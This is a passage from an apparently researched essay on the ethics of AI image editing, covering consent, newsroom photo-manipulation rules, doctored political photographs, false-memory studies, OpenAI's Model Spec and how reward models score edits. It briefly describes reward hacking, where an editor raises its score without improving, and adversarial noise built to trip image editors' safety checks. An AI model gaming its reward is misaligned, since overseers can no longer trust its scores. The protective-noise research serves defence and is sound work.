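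Children can't consent to sexual pictures, so, as Benn argues, any such picture of an identifiable child wrongs that child. A parent can usually decide about ordinary edits, as parents decide about haircuts. But the child will live with the picture longer than the parent will, which is a reason to be careful about anything embarrassing. Digital Watch notes that OpenAI's Sora rules applied stricter moderation to photographs of children and people who merely looked young.

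### Protecting one's own photographs

If providers won't ask for consent, people might make their photographs hard to edit. The usual method adds noise, meaning changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice but chosen to disrupt editing software. Attempts to edit the photograph then fail or produce a different face.

Adding noise to a photograph can protect it from editors whose inner workings researchers can inspect. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) targeted the parts of the model that carry information from the original photograph into the edited one. In tests on two open models, Flux Kontext and Step1X-Edit, the noise consistently blocked unwanted edits, and the edited pictures no longer preserved the person's identity. The protected photograph still looked good.

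Most people who misuse a photograph will use a commercial product, whose design is secret. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that earlier all-purpose noise doesn't work on such systems, including OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. Its method targets the safety checks around the model, so that they flag a harmless photograph as forbidden and the product refuses to edit it. *Copying As Defense* (2026) tries to make the editor return a copy of the original. Both methods try to find a weakness that many editors share, and a provider could remove that weakness in its next update without meaning to harm anyone.

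Testing protections against image editors on photographs of real people also raises a question of consent. *VETO* (2026), which studies protection against the strongest editors, used only AI-generated test photographs, partly to avoid using real people's faces. Its results may therefore not carry over fully to real photographs. Websites also compress and resize uploads, and *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) examines whether the protective noise survives these changes.

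Another method is to hide faces from the editor. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes software that masks each face before the photograph leaves the user's device and restores it after the edit. The software can handle each face in a family portrait separately, and it needs no help from the company that runs the editor. It suits a user who wants to protect relatives from that company, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to harm them, because that user will leave the faces unmasked.

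Noise at least doesn't depend on the user's goodwill, but like the opt-out list, it leaves the work to the person at risk, who has to add it to every photograph before it goes online. The colleague can't add it to the portrait the company published years ago, or to one somebody else took at the office party.

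## The case for protecting the audience from deception

Consent can't protect the voters in the rally case, because they aren't in the photograph. They need some assurance that the square was as full as it looks. News organisations gave readers that kind of assurance long before AI, and their rules on editing photographs are the oldest detailed account of what photo editors owe their audience.

### What newsrooms allow

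The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, wrote down its rules for editing photographs in 1990, when it was replacing chemical darkrooms with computers. In a memorandum reprinted in Nieman Reports, the AP told staff that "Our pictures must always tell the truth". Photographers could crop a picture and lighten or darken parts of it, as they had in the darkroom, but they could retouch only dust and scratches.

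The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), a US professional body, approved its own statement that November, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The statement condemned altering a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public". The NPPA's current code, which binds entrants to its Best of Photojournalism contest, forbids manipulation that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects".

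The 2016 text of Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* is more specific. It lists the few adjustments photographers may make and requires anyone who wants to do more to ask a picture desk. Materially altering a picture leads to dismissal. Reuters' *Standards & Values* keeps the general ban on altering images. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, which sets the rules for the 2026 edition of a leading photojournalism contest, covers AI tools in the most detail.

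The table compares the four. The AP column includes later rules from CUNY Graduate School of Journalism's *Photo Ethics* and Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*. Generative fill uses AI to invent part of a picture, and AI upscaling uses it to enlarge a picture by inventing fine detail.

| Edit | Associated Press | NPPA (Best of Photojournalism) | Reuters | World Press Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
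| Cropping | Allowed | No specific rule, but no extending the frame | Allowed unless it cuts out information of journalistic value | Allowed for extraneous details |
| Toning and colour | Minimal changes only | Allowed within normal limits | Minor changes only | Allowed if it doesn't alter content |
| Noise removal | No specific rule | No specific rule | Only if a picture desk agrees | Allowed to a limited extent |
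| Removing an object | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Generative fill | Forbidden | Forbidden, like any added object | Forbidden, like any addition | Forbidden |
| AI upscaling | No specific rule, but AI may not add anything | No specific rule | Not among the permitted steps | Forbidden |

Other agencies have similar rules. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* bans using AI tools to edit news pictures, with a narrow exception for retouching staged portraits. The German agency dpa (2026) won't distribute news photographs generated or manipulated with AI.

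### Why a few pixels can matter more than all of them

All four organisations allow toning, which can change every pixel in a photograph, but forbid removing a person from a crowd, which may change very few. The two edits differ in what they lead viewers to believe. Slightly brightening a street doesn't mislead viewers about what was there, but removing someone who was standing on the corner will make them conclude that nobody was there.

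Campbell (2014), in *The Integrity of the Image*, found wide agreement among 45 professionals in 15 countries that manipulation means adding or removing content in order to mislead. They had more trouble with colour, because nobody could say exactly where a "minor" change becomes an "excessive" one. Campbell recalls a Swiss tabloid that deceived its readers by recolouring water to look like blood in a photograph of the scene of the 1997 Luxor massacre in Egypt.

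In practice, agencies enforce rules stricter than this test. J-Source reports that AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelancer who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize, for removing a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian rebel fighter. The missing camera is unlikely to have changed anyone's understanding of the war.

There are still good reasons for the strictness. A photographer on deadline will struggle to judge which details readers will later care about. A ban on all removals is also easy to enforce, because judges can compare a photo with the original camera file, as World Press Photo does, while nobody can verify what the photographer intended. The ban is only a rough test of whether viewers will be misled, but it works because news photographers rarely need to remove anything.

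### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

On 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales smiling with her three children. The princess had had abdominal surgery in January, and rumours about her health were spreading online. The palace credited the picture to Prince William, and news agencies distributed it around the world.

People soon noticed oddities, including a cuff of Princess Charlotte's cardigan that didn't line up. That evening AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty issued what agencies call a kill order, telling their customers to stop using the picture. The British agency PA followed the next day, after asking the palace for an explanation and not getting one. The Princess of Wales then apologised, writing that "like many amateur photographers" she occasionally experimented with editing.

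University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is ‘too edited’* (2024) points out that the withdrawal meant only that the photograph fell short of the agencies' standards, not that it was fake. The same edits would have bothered nobody if the family had kept the picture at home, but the public was studying it for signs of how the princess was, and the agencies could no longer vouch for it.

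The suspicion then spread to genuine footage. When a video of the princess at a farm shop appeared a week later, some people insisted that it showed a double. Others said that the video in which she announced her cancer diagnosis was an AI fake.

### The White House's altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an official of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was a pastor. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong looking calm as an officer led her away. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) established that the official White House account posted the same photograph about half an hour later, altered to show her in tears.

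The picture carried text calling her a "far-left agitator". It had no watermark or other sign of alteration, and NOTUS noted in *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* (2026) that viewers could spot the change only by comparing it with the earlier version. Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she doesn't appear to cry at any point in his video of more than seven minutes. An agent who is also recording tells her in the video that the footage won't go on Twitter and says, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

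Asked about the picture, the White House pointed to a post in which its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote, "The memes will continue." The administration had posted many AI images before, but Fortune (2026) describes those as cartoonlike, and this one was realistic. A cartoonlike meme shows viewers what the government thinks of someone, but the altered photograph also misrepresented how Levy Armstrong had behaved.

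The NPPA responded the next day with a statement opposing "the manipulation of journalistic imagery that misleads the public", especially when official government channels distribute it (PetaPixel, *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images*, 2026). The association applied its usual test, although no journalist had made the edit. A committee of the Society of Professional Journalists asked the administration to take the picture down, warning that others could republish it "stripped of context" (Phoenix SPJ, *SPJ calls on administration to remove fake image of Minneapolis protester*, 2026).

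Levy Armstrong had her own complaint. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that the picture made her look weak and scared, which some people might take for guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, doubted that it would lead a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any real penalty, and considered the federal prosecution itself the greater outrage. That prosecution was still before the court in November 2026 (Burris, *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*).

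The edit also hurt the White House's credibility somewhat. The Levy Armstrong picture gave reporters more reason to ask whether other pictures it presented were real, and the White House had to assure NOTUS that the photographs of ICE detainees Donald Trump had shown reporters that week had not been digitally altered.

### Photographs as a check on what people say

In 1990 the writer Fred Ritchin warned on American breakfast television about a new program called Photoshop. The Signal's *We've been here before* quotes an exchange in which he said that when an eyewitness and a government disagree, "it's one person's word against another", but people who see a photograph tend to believe that what it shows happened.

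The philosopher Regina Rini developed a similar idea in a 2020 paper, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*. We learn most of what we know from other people's testimony, and recordings help keep that testimony honest in two ways. They settle particular disputes, as the husband's video did for Levy Armstrong. They also deter people from lying in the first place, because anyone tempted to lie about a public event has to consider that somebody may have recorded it. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop, a safeguard behind ordinary trust. If fakes become common enough, recordings will no longer settle disputes or deter lying.

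Rini wrote mainly about video and audio, which were then much harder to fake than photographs. But the argument applies to any kind of picture that people still treat as a record.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Don Fallis argues that convincing fakes reduce the information recordings carry. On his account, a recording carries information about an event to the extent that we would be more likely to see the recording if the event had happened than if it hadn't. Convincing fakes narrow that gap by making us more likely to see such a recording when the event didn't happen.

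Some invented numbers illustrate the effect in the rally case. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the square was full or half empty. If it was full, there is an 80% chance that a picture of a full square will circulate. If it was half empty, any such picture would be fake, and the chance of one circulating is 1% when fakes are hard to make. On seeing the picture, the voter should be about 99% sure that the square was full. If image editors raise the chance of a fake to 40%, the voter should be only 67% sure. This is a loss to the voter even if the picture is genuine and they have never seen a fake.

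Joshua Habgood-Coote objected in 2023, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, that such arguments credit the camera for reliability that people maintain. Photographers have faked pictures since the nineteenth century, but photographs remained useful because professions and institutions policed how people made and used them. World Press Photo made a similar point that year when it explained its AI rules. Photographers can stage events and captions can mislead, so the photographer, picture editor and publisher all have to be trustworthy.

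This is a good reason not to expect the end of knowledge, but it is less reassuring about pictures taken by strangers. A bystander who photographs a police beating has no reputation and no editors to vouch for the picture. People used to believe such photographs largely because they were hard to fake. If trust has to come from institutions, people will still mostly believe established newspapers but will be much less likely to believe the bystander.

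### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way convincing fakes benefit people who never make one. Once everyone knows that pictures can be faked, someone caught in a genuine picture can claim it is fake.

People have already dismissed real crowd photographs as fake. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport, but reporters and other footage confirmed that thousands of people had been there. In April 2026, the Philippine photographers who cover presidential events complained in SunStar's *Condemning the spread of misinformation on Araw ng Kagitingan coverage* (2026) that people online were wrongly calling their pictures of a national holiday recycled or fabricated.

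Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the dividend in *The Liar's Dividend*, which appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. That response won back more support than an apology or silence did. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

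The last result supports Rini, since video was still working as a backstop. It may not hold for long, because the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available. They also didn't test still photographs, which people have known for decades can be altered, so the liar's dividend could be larger for photographs than for video.

### What altered photographs do to memory and belief

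None of this would matter much if people ignored doctored pictures. In *Changing History* (2007), Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus tested whether people do ignore them. They showed Italian participants photographs of two protests, either original or doctored, and then asked them about the events.

The first photograph was the famous one of a man standing in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. People who saw a version with crowds of onlookers added gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part. The second showed a peaceful march in Rome in 2003 against the Iraq war. The researchers added riot police and a masked demonstrator, and people who saw that version remembered more violence, injuries and property damage. They also said they were less inclined to join a protest in future.

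The Tiananmen result is close to the rally case because a photograph with an invented crowd changed what people believed about the size of the real one. The result may not show a change in memory, since most participants knew the event only through the media and may have treated the photograph as new evidence, but that difference hardly matters to the rival campaign.

*Synthetic Human Memories*, a 2024 study by Pat Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, used AI edits and separated memory from new evidence more cleanly. All 200 participants first looked at a set of original photographs and then did an unrelated task. Next, 50 saw the originals again, 50 saw AI-edited versions, 50 saw AI videos made from the originals, and 50 saw AI videos made from the edited versions. All participants then answered questions about the photographs they had seen at the start.

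The edited stills significantly increased false memories. The videos made from edited pictures had the largest effect, producing about twice as many false memories as the originals did, and people were also more confident in those memories. But the participants had no personal connection to most of what they saw and had looked at it only a short time before. People probably remember their own weddings better than the participants remembered these images.

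Doctored photographs can change people's memories of their own lives. In a 2002 experiment by Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and colleagues, relatives of 20 adults secretly supplied childhood photographs, and the researchers pasted the participants into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride that had never happened. After three interviews, half of the participants remembered at least something about the ride. Garry and Wade later found that a written false story produced such memories more often than a doctored photograph did.

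Together, these experiments show that altered pictures can mislead people who have no reason to suspect them. They provide much less evidence about how long the effect lasts, or about people who have learned to distrust whatever they see online.

### Which newsroom rules to keep outside the newsroom

It would be silly for an image editor to refuse to remove the strangers from the family's beach photograph because World Press Photo would disqualify the result. A newspaper promises its readers that its photographs show what happened, but the woman on the beach has made no such promise to her relatives.

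The contest's rules don't even fit most honest photographers. According to Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, the 2026 rules exclude phone pictures taken in portrait mode, panorama mode or with HDR, which combines several exposures so that bright and dark areas both come out well. Many people use these modes without thinking about it. Campbell warned in 2014 that most digital cameras capture data that software has to turn into a picture, so there is no untouched original to compare with an edit.

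News organisations relax their rules when the audience expects something different. The NPPA's contest, for example, lets photographers construct a portrait as long as the caption identifies it as one. But they still ask in every case whether viewers will come away with a false belief, and that test works just as well for a chatbot's users.

That test allows a joke if people can tell it is one. The first court to judge David Bendels's altered picture of Nancy Faeser used much the same standard. The test also permits most family edits, though the balloon study is a reason to hesitate before inventing a childhood event for someone who might come to believe it happened.

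A private picture can also become evidence. Someone may send a photograph of a dented car to an insurer, or one of a flat to a possible tenant. The Princess of Wales's portrait became evidence when the palace gave it to news agencies during a public argument about her health. So a user's promise to the audience depends on where the picture goes, which the image editor usually can't detect.

The interests of the audience and the depicted person sometimes coincide. World Press Photo counts removing physical marks from someone's body as manipulation, so its rule would have protected Rhiannon Morgan, whose skin was smoothed in a workplace newsletter, without anyone having to ask what she wanted. In other cases the interests conflict, as when AP's later rules forbid photographers to obscure the face of someone who wants to stay anonymous.

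Protecting the audience from deception also doesn't protect the colleague undressed in an edited picture if the picture is labeled as fake. A rule against deception alone would allow an image editor to make that picture, so protecting the audience can't be the editor's only aim.

### Who owes the audience the truth

The publisher has the clearest duty because it decides what to present as a record and has a reputation to lose. The agencies met this duty when they withdrew the royal portrait, even though they hadn't made the edits and didn't know who had.

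The White House knowingly broke the same duty. No professional code binds a government press office, and the photographers' association could only protest. A rule for publishers does not protect people when the publisher is the one deceiving them.

The user also has a duty, because the user knows what the picture is for. A designer may want tears added to a face for a film poster that nobody will mistake for news, and a propagandist could word a request almost identically.

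The company behind the image editor knows less than either of them, but it is often the only party that can intervene before the picture is made. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the *New York Times*, which got nearly identical pictures of Levy Armstrong by asking Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's original. The news aggregator Particle News reports that in a similar trial by Gizmodo, Gemini and ChatGPT made the crying edit while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. Refusal is therefore possible, though these are single trials and a determined press office could still hire someone to make the edit in Photoshop.

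A general image editor should be most careful when a realistic edit changes a fact that viewers would use the picture as evidence for, and when that fact matters to people other than the user. For example, it should be more careful about making a lawyer appear to weep during her arrest than about removing strangers from a family's beach photo. It shouldn't try to enforce a newsroom's rules on everyone.

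In the rally case, the campaign volunteer bears most of the blame, because the volunteer knows the square was half empty. The campaign shares the blame if it publishes the picture as a photograph of the event, and a newspaper that receives the picture should check it before printing. The image editor can't determine whether the volunteer wants to fool voters or plan the seating for the next rally. But the picture shows a real candidate on a real stage, and voters would use it to judge the size of the crowd. The editor should decline to make a realistic version and offer an obvious illustration instead, which would work almost as well for planning the seating but wouldn't fool voters.

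## The case for rules acceptable to everyone affected

Requiring consent does not protect the voters in the rally case, while banning deception does not protect the colleague shown undressed. On the fourth view, the editor should follow rules that users, depicted people and audiences could all reasonably accept, rather than the wishes of any one party. Each party will sometimes lose out under these rules.

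### What the operator wants and what others bear

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two ideas that people often confuse when they ask for AI that does what "we" want. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one example, an engineer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays the engineer, the problem is one of direct alignment, because the engineer gave the system too narrow a goal. If the engineer doesn't mind, the problem is one of social alignment, because the system does what its operator wants but harms society.

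Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. For Korinek and Balwit, an AI system creates one when it affects people without their agreement and whoever benefits doesn't compensate them. Their examples include invading people's privacy and manipulating them, which resemble what happens to the colleague and the voters. Externalities can also be positive, like the bit of privacy the beach edit gives the strangers.

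Korinek and Balwit expect the creator of a system to work mainly on direct alignment, and warn that social alignment "may be an afterthought". Competition between image editors also favors users. A user whose editor botches faces can switch to a rival, but a colleague in the photo isn't a customer and can't put the same pressure on the company. Preference training increases this imbalance because the people judging the edits stand in for the user. Third parties therefore depend mostly on rules.

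New technology can also create a need for new rules. Korinek and Balwit point out that governments once reserved surveillance for important suspects because it took so much labour, so a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI removed that protection by greatly reducing the labour. Similarly, making fake nudes used to require skill that most people with a grudge didn't have, but AI has made it easy.

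These rules need not prevent every externality. A ban on any edit that bothers anyone would forbid nearly all satire and probably some ordinary edits to family portraits. Somebody still has to decide which effects on others are serious enough to stop an edit.

### Standards that fit a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target, even the user's own. People's preferences change and conflict from one context to another. The usual theory of rational choice also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a wish to humiliate a colleague counts as much as a wish for a tidier beach. They propose that AI systems should instead meet "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

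Human jobs already work roughly like this. A wedding photo retoucher serves the couple and will remove a rubbish bin from the background without asking why, but would refuse to put a guest's head on a naked body. The couple couldn't call that refusal bad service, because making such an edit was never part of the job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different systems to have different standards. A news agency's editor could follow World Press Photo's rules, while a film studio's editor could freely add invented crowds, since cinema audiences expect them. Standards are harder to set for a general-purpose editor because it serves everybody and usually has no information about where a picture will be used.

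The paper recommends contractualist methods, which look for rules that each person could reasonably accept. It is presented as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and it doesn't set a standard for image editors. One way to apply its recommendation is to compare individual complaints, asking how bad a rule is for the person it hurts most and how bad the alternative would be for someone else.

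The woman on the beach would lose her picture if a rule required the strangers' consent to remove them. A rule that lets users remove bystanders takes nothing from the strangers that they would notice. She therefore has the stronger complaint, and the editor should do as she asks.

A man who wants a picture of his colleague undressed loses very little if the editor refuses, but the colleague may have to live with the picture for years if it complies. The colleague could reasonably reject any rule that allows such edits, even if the picture were labeled and a thousand other users were satisfied.

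The rally case is less straightforward, because no single voter loses much by overestimating a crowd, so each voter's complaint looks hardly bigger than the volunteer's. But the volunteer can still have an image that is clearly an illustration, and so loses little if the editor refuses to make a realistic one. The same rule would also stop the rival campaign from filling its own square with a fake crowd next week, which gives the volunteer a selfish reason to accept it.

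This approach gives sensible answers in some cases that are hard for the other views. Nobody is worse off if an editor leaves skin alone unless the user asks for retouching, and this rule would prevent accidents like the one Rhiannon Morgan suspected. Politicians and their critics might both accept a rule that allows altered photographs in satire if the post makes clear that they are altered. David Bendels could have followed that rule and still made his point about Nancy Faeser, though a little less sharply.

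The test depends on what "reasonably" means, and people who disagree about satire will also disagree about what a politician can reasonably reject. The test doesn't settle that disagreement, but it requires whoever writes the rule to state what each party stands to lose.

### OpenAI's order of priority

A provider has to turn such ideas into instructions that a model can follow. OpenAI tries to do this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so the usage policies and separate checks on pictures also apply.

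The core of the Spec is a "chain of command", which settles whose instructions win when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order, from highest to lowest, that the company set in September 2025:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: further rules that developers and users can't override.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
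4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: weak defaults, such as tone, that give way even to hints.

A hard rule bars the model from helping with a bomb, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The rule against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally insult a user who asks to be insulted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version and found the chain of command essentially unchanged.

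Nobody outside the conversation, including the colleague in the photograph and the voters, can give the model instructions at any level of this order. Their interests count only if the rules require the model to consider them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated a goal of models "aligned with the needs of users and developers", and mentioned other people only in a line about preventing "serious harm to users or others".

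The new version gives them somewhat more weight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which sounds much like a role-based standard. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", and it means the intent of the people the model works for.

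A protection that the user can switch off does little to protect other people from that user, so it matters how high in the order a protection sits. The October revision moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level down to user level, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override user-level principles. The change may matter little here, because OpenAI introduced the rule for models that take actions in the world, and Mowshowitz, who regrets the move, passes on an assessment that it makes no practical difference. The root rules also now put more emphasis on private information and on breaking the law, which helps the colleague wherever fake nudes are illegal but doesn't help Morgan.

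OpenAI deliberately doesn't ask its models to work out what is best for humanity and act on it. It argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Korinek and Balwit similarly worry that a perfectly altruistic operator would become a dictator as soon as they were wrong about what society wants. This is a good reason not to have an editor make a new ethical judgment for every photograph, but its fixed rules can still take third parties into account.

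### When the company writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Product, legal and communications are among the departments that weigh in. One of the three goals in the 2025 version was to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. That goal protects people whose mistreatment would cause a lawsuit or a scandal, but it would have given a provider no reason to think about a smoothed face in a workplace newsletter until a journalist asked about it.

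OpenAI answers that it publishes the rules so that people can criticise them, and in its release notes it credits public input for several of the September 2025 changes. Publication helps. Mowshowitz could spot the demoted rule only because both versions were public. But people don't agree to a rule just by being able to read it, and OpenAI decides which criticisms to act on.

Partly for this reason, Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems instead of relying on operators to behave well. They add that software can be easier to check than people. Bias was hard to show when individual loan officers decided who got credit, but an outsider can run thousands of test cases through an algorithm. The same can be done with an image editor, as BBC Wales did on a tiny scale. The law could then require providers to pass such tests.

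### People who can't be in the room

A company can't negotiate with the colleague in a photograph, because nobody knows in advance whose photograph someone will upload. This is less of a problem for general rules than for single edits. Nearly everyone appears in photographs, looks at them and sometimes edits them, so a cross-section of the public includes all three kinds of interest.

The risks are uneven, though. Most sexual deepfakes depict women, and a few hundred people picked at random would probably include nobody with Morgan's rare skin condition. Any panel that writes the rules therefore needs to overrepresent the people most at risk. Even then, the panel can only guess how much the particular colleague will mind.

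Agreement also gets harder as the group grows, which Korinek and Balwit readily concede. Voting may not produce an answer even if everyone is honest. Suppose that a provider could refuse a certain kind of edit, allow it with a label, or simply allow it, and that the public splits into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Label | Allow |
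| Moderate | Label | Allow | Refuse |
| Sceptical of labels | Allow | Refuse | Label |

Two groups out of three prefer refusing over labelling, two prefer labelling over allowing, and two prefer allowing over refusing. Whatever the provider picks, a majority would prefer another option. Condorcet noticed this voting problem in 1785, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can always avoid such problems unless it lets one person decide.

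Korinek and Balwit reply that people don't need to agree on everything. A system can follow the rankings that nearly everyone shares and leave the rest open. Almost nobody defends editing a picture to undress a colleague, so a ban on that can apply everywhere. People disagree about whether many other edits are in good taste, but agree that the choice is the user's own business. Some conflicts remain. Removing a woman's headscarf from a picture may humiliate her in one country and mean very little in another. A rule based on what the depicted person would consider intimate handles this better than a fixed list of body parts, but the editor has to know something about her to apply it.

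### When a majority outvotes one victim

A provider can't solve all this just by collecting preferences from more people, including third parties, and training the editor on the total. Suppose that 99 people in an office would each get one unit of amusement from a degrading fake of a colleague, who would lose 80 units. If everyone has one vote, the vote favors the fake by 99 to 1. If the provider instead adds up gains and losses, counting the colleague's loss in full, the total still favors it by 19 units.

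*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) analyses what standard preference training does when people disagree. Under some simplifying assumptions, pooling everyone's judgements has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking one judge at random for each question and following that judge's preference. How strongly the others feel hardly matters, so in the worst case a small group with a lot at stake loses to a large majority that barely cares.

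They then tested several methods on real choices, including those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Under both pooled training and a method that maximised total welfare, some of these people ended up worse off than if the system had picked between the replies at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a floor, a limit on how badly the system may treat any one person. In the office example, a floor of minus 10 would block the fake. The floor lowered the average benefit, mostly because it meant accommodating a few people with unusual preferences.

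The worst case didn't generally arise in their data, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots but less so about image editors, because none of the data involved pictures, and one person has a great deal to lose from a fake nude while everyone else has very little.

A floor also protects only the people whose preferences the developer has collected, so it doesn't protect the colleague, who isn't among the judges who train the image editor. Zhi-Xuan et al. object that current training confuses what people prefer overall with their judgement about a particular norm, which suggests a way around this problem. A developer could ask the judges which picture they like better and, separately, whether an edit breaks an agreed rule, such as the rule against undressing people. The judges can answer the second question without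 having met the colleague.

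## What preference training rewards and how limits can be added to it

Developers of reward models could ask judges whether an edit breaks an agreed rule, but so far they have asked other questions. Their scoring guides are detailed enough to show how preference training would affect an editor's response to a harmful request, and where a developer could add a limit.

### How EditReward scores an edit

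Wu and colleagues presented EditReward at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and documented it unusually well. They took 9,557 photographs with instructions from six collections, most of them existing tests for image editors. Six editing models produced 12 attempts at each instruction, and annotators judged seven of these, picked at random. The seven edits for each instruction form 21 pairs, which gives the collection its 200,000 comparisons.

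An edit earned the top score of 4 for following the instruction if it did everything the user asked and changed nothing else. Annotators gave a lower score if the edit missed part of the instruction, got it wrong or left the photograph unchanged. To earn a 4 for visual quality, the edit had to be "undetectable".

The woman who wants strangers removed from her beach photograph would probably choose the same standards. But an undetectable edit also deceives voters in the rally case, and an editor asked to undress a colleague in a photograph could refuse by returning it unchanged.

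The annotators agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 on how well an edit followed the instruction and 0.60 on visual quality. Three annotators scored each edit in the 500 test groups, but only one scored each edit in the training data.

For each edit, the reward model predicts both marks, along with how uncertain each one is, and averages the two. For any pair of edits, these predictions imply a probability that a judge would prefer the edit that actually won. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance and about 2.3 if it gave the winner a 10% chance, so confident mistakes change the model most.

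Wu and colleagues also tried counting only the lower of the two scores, so that a beautiful picture couldn't make up for ignoring the instruction. Averaging the scores matched human choices better, at 64% against 60% on the public test GenAI-Bench. The finished model therefore lets one quality compensate for another. If a developer simply included a score for harm to third parties in the average, a picture's beauty could compensate for that harm too.

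The best version matched human choices 65.7% of the time on the same test, ahead of GPT-5 at 59.6%. Its known faults include a bias towards bright, saturated colours. It gave one garish picture 3.8 out of 4, while human experts gave it 2.0, and gave another edit 3.5 although the background was badly distorted.

Such faults matter because training can magnify them. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) lists reward hacking among the dangers developers must avoid. This happens when a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. An editor trained heavily on EditReward's score might learn to make every picture too bright.

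Wu and colleagues used the score to choose training data from 46,000 examples, which took about a quarter of a second each to score. Training on the best 20,000 worked better than training on the best 10,000 or 30,000. They thought the smaller set had too few examples and the larger one had too many poor ones. This kind of selection removes clumsy fakes but still leaves convincing ones in the training data.

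### What other scoring guides include

Later systems evaluate edits by similar criteria but in more detail. For *EditHF-1M*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank more than a million edits by 23 models, producing 29 million preference pairs. They added a third dimension, attribute preservation, which covers whether the person in the picture still looks like the same person and whether other details survive the edit.

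The 43 editing tasks include changing someone's expression, which is what the White House did to the arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Annotators using this guide would have checked whether the picture showed her crying, whether it looked real and whether she was still recognisable. The higher the picture scores on each of these, the worse it is for her.

Li and colleagues, who developed HP-Edit, score edits on a single scale, giving 0 to an edit that "does not follow the instruction at all". They convert the scores into rewards between 0 and 1 on a curve, so a 0 becomes about 0.007, a 3 becomes 0.73 and a 5 becomes 0.99. Suppose an editor makes eight attempts at a request, returning the photograph unchanged seven times and complying once. The attempt that complied gets a reward of about 0.99 and the others get almost 0, so training shifts the editor towards complying. If all eight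 attempts return the photograph unchanged, training doesn't shift the editor, because no attempt gets a reward above the average.

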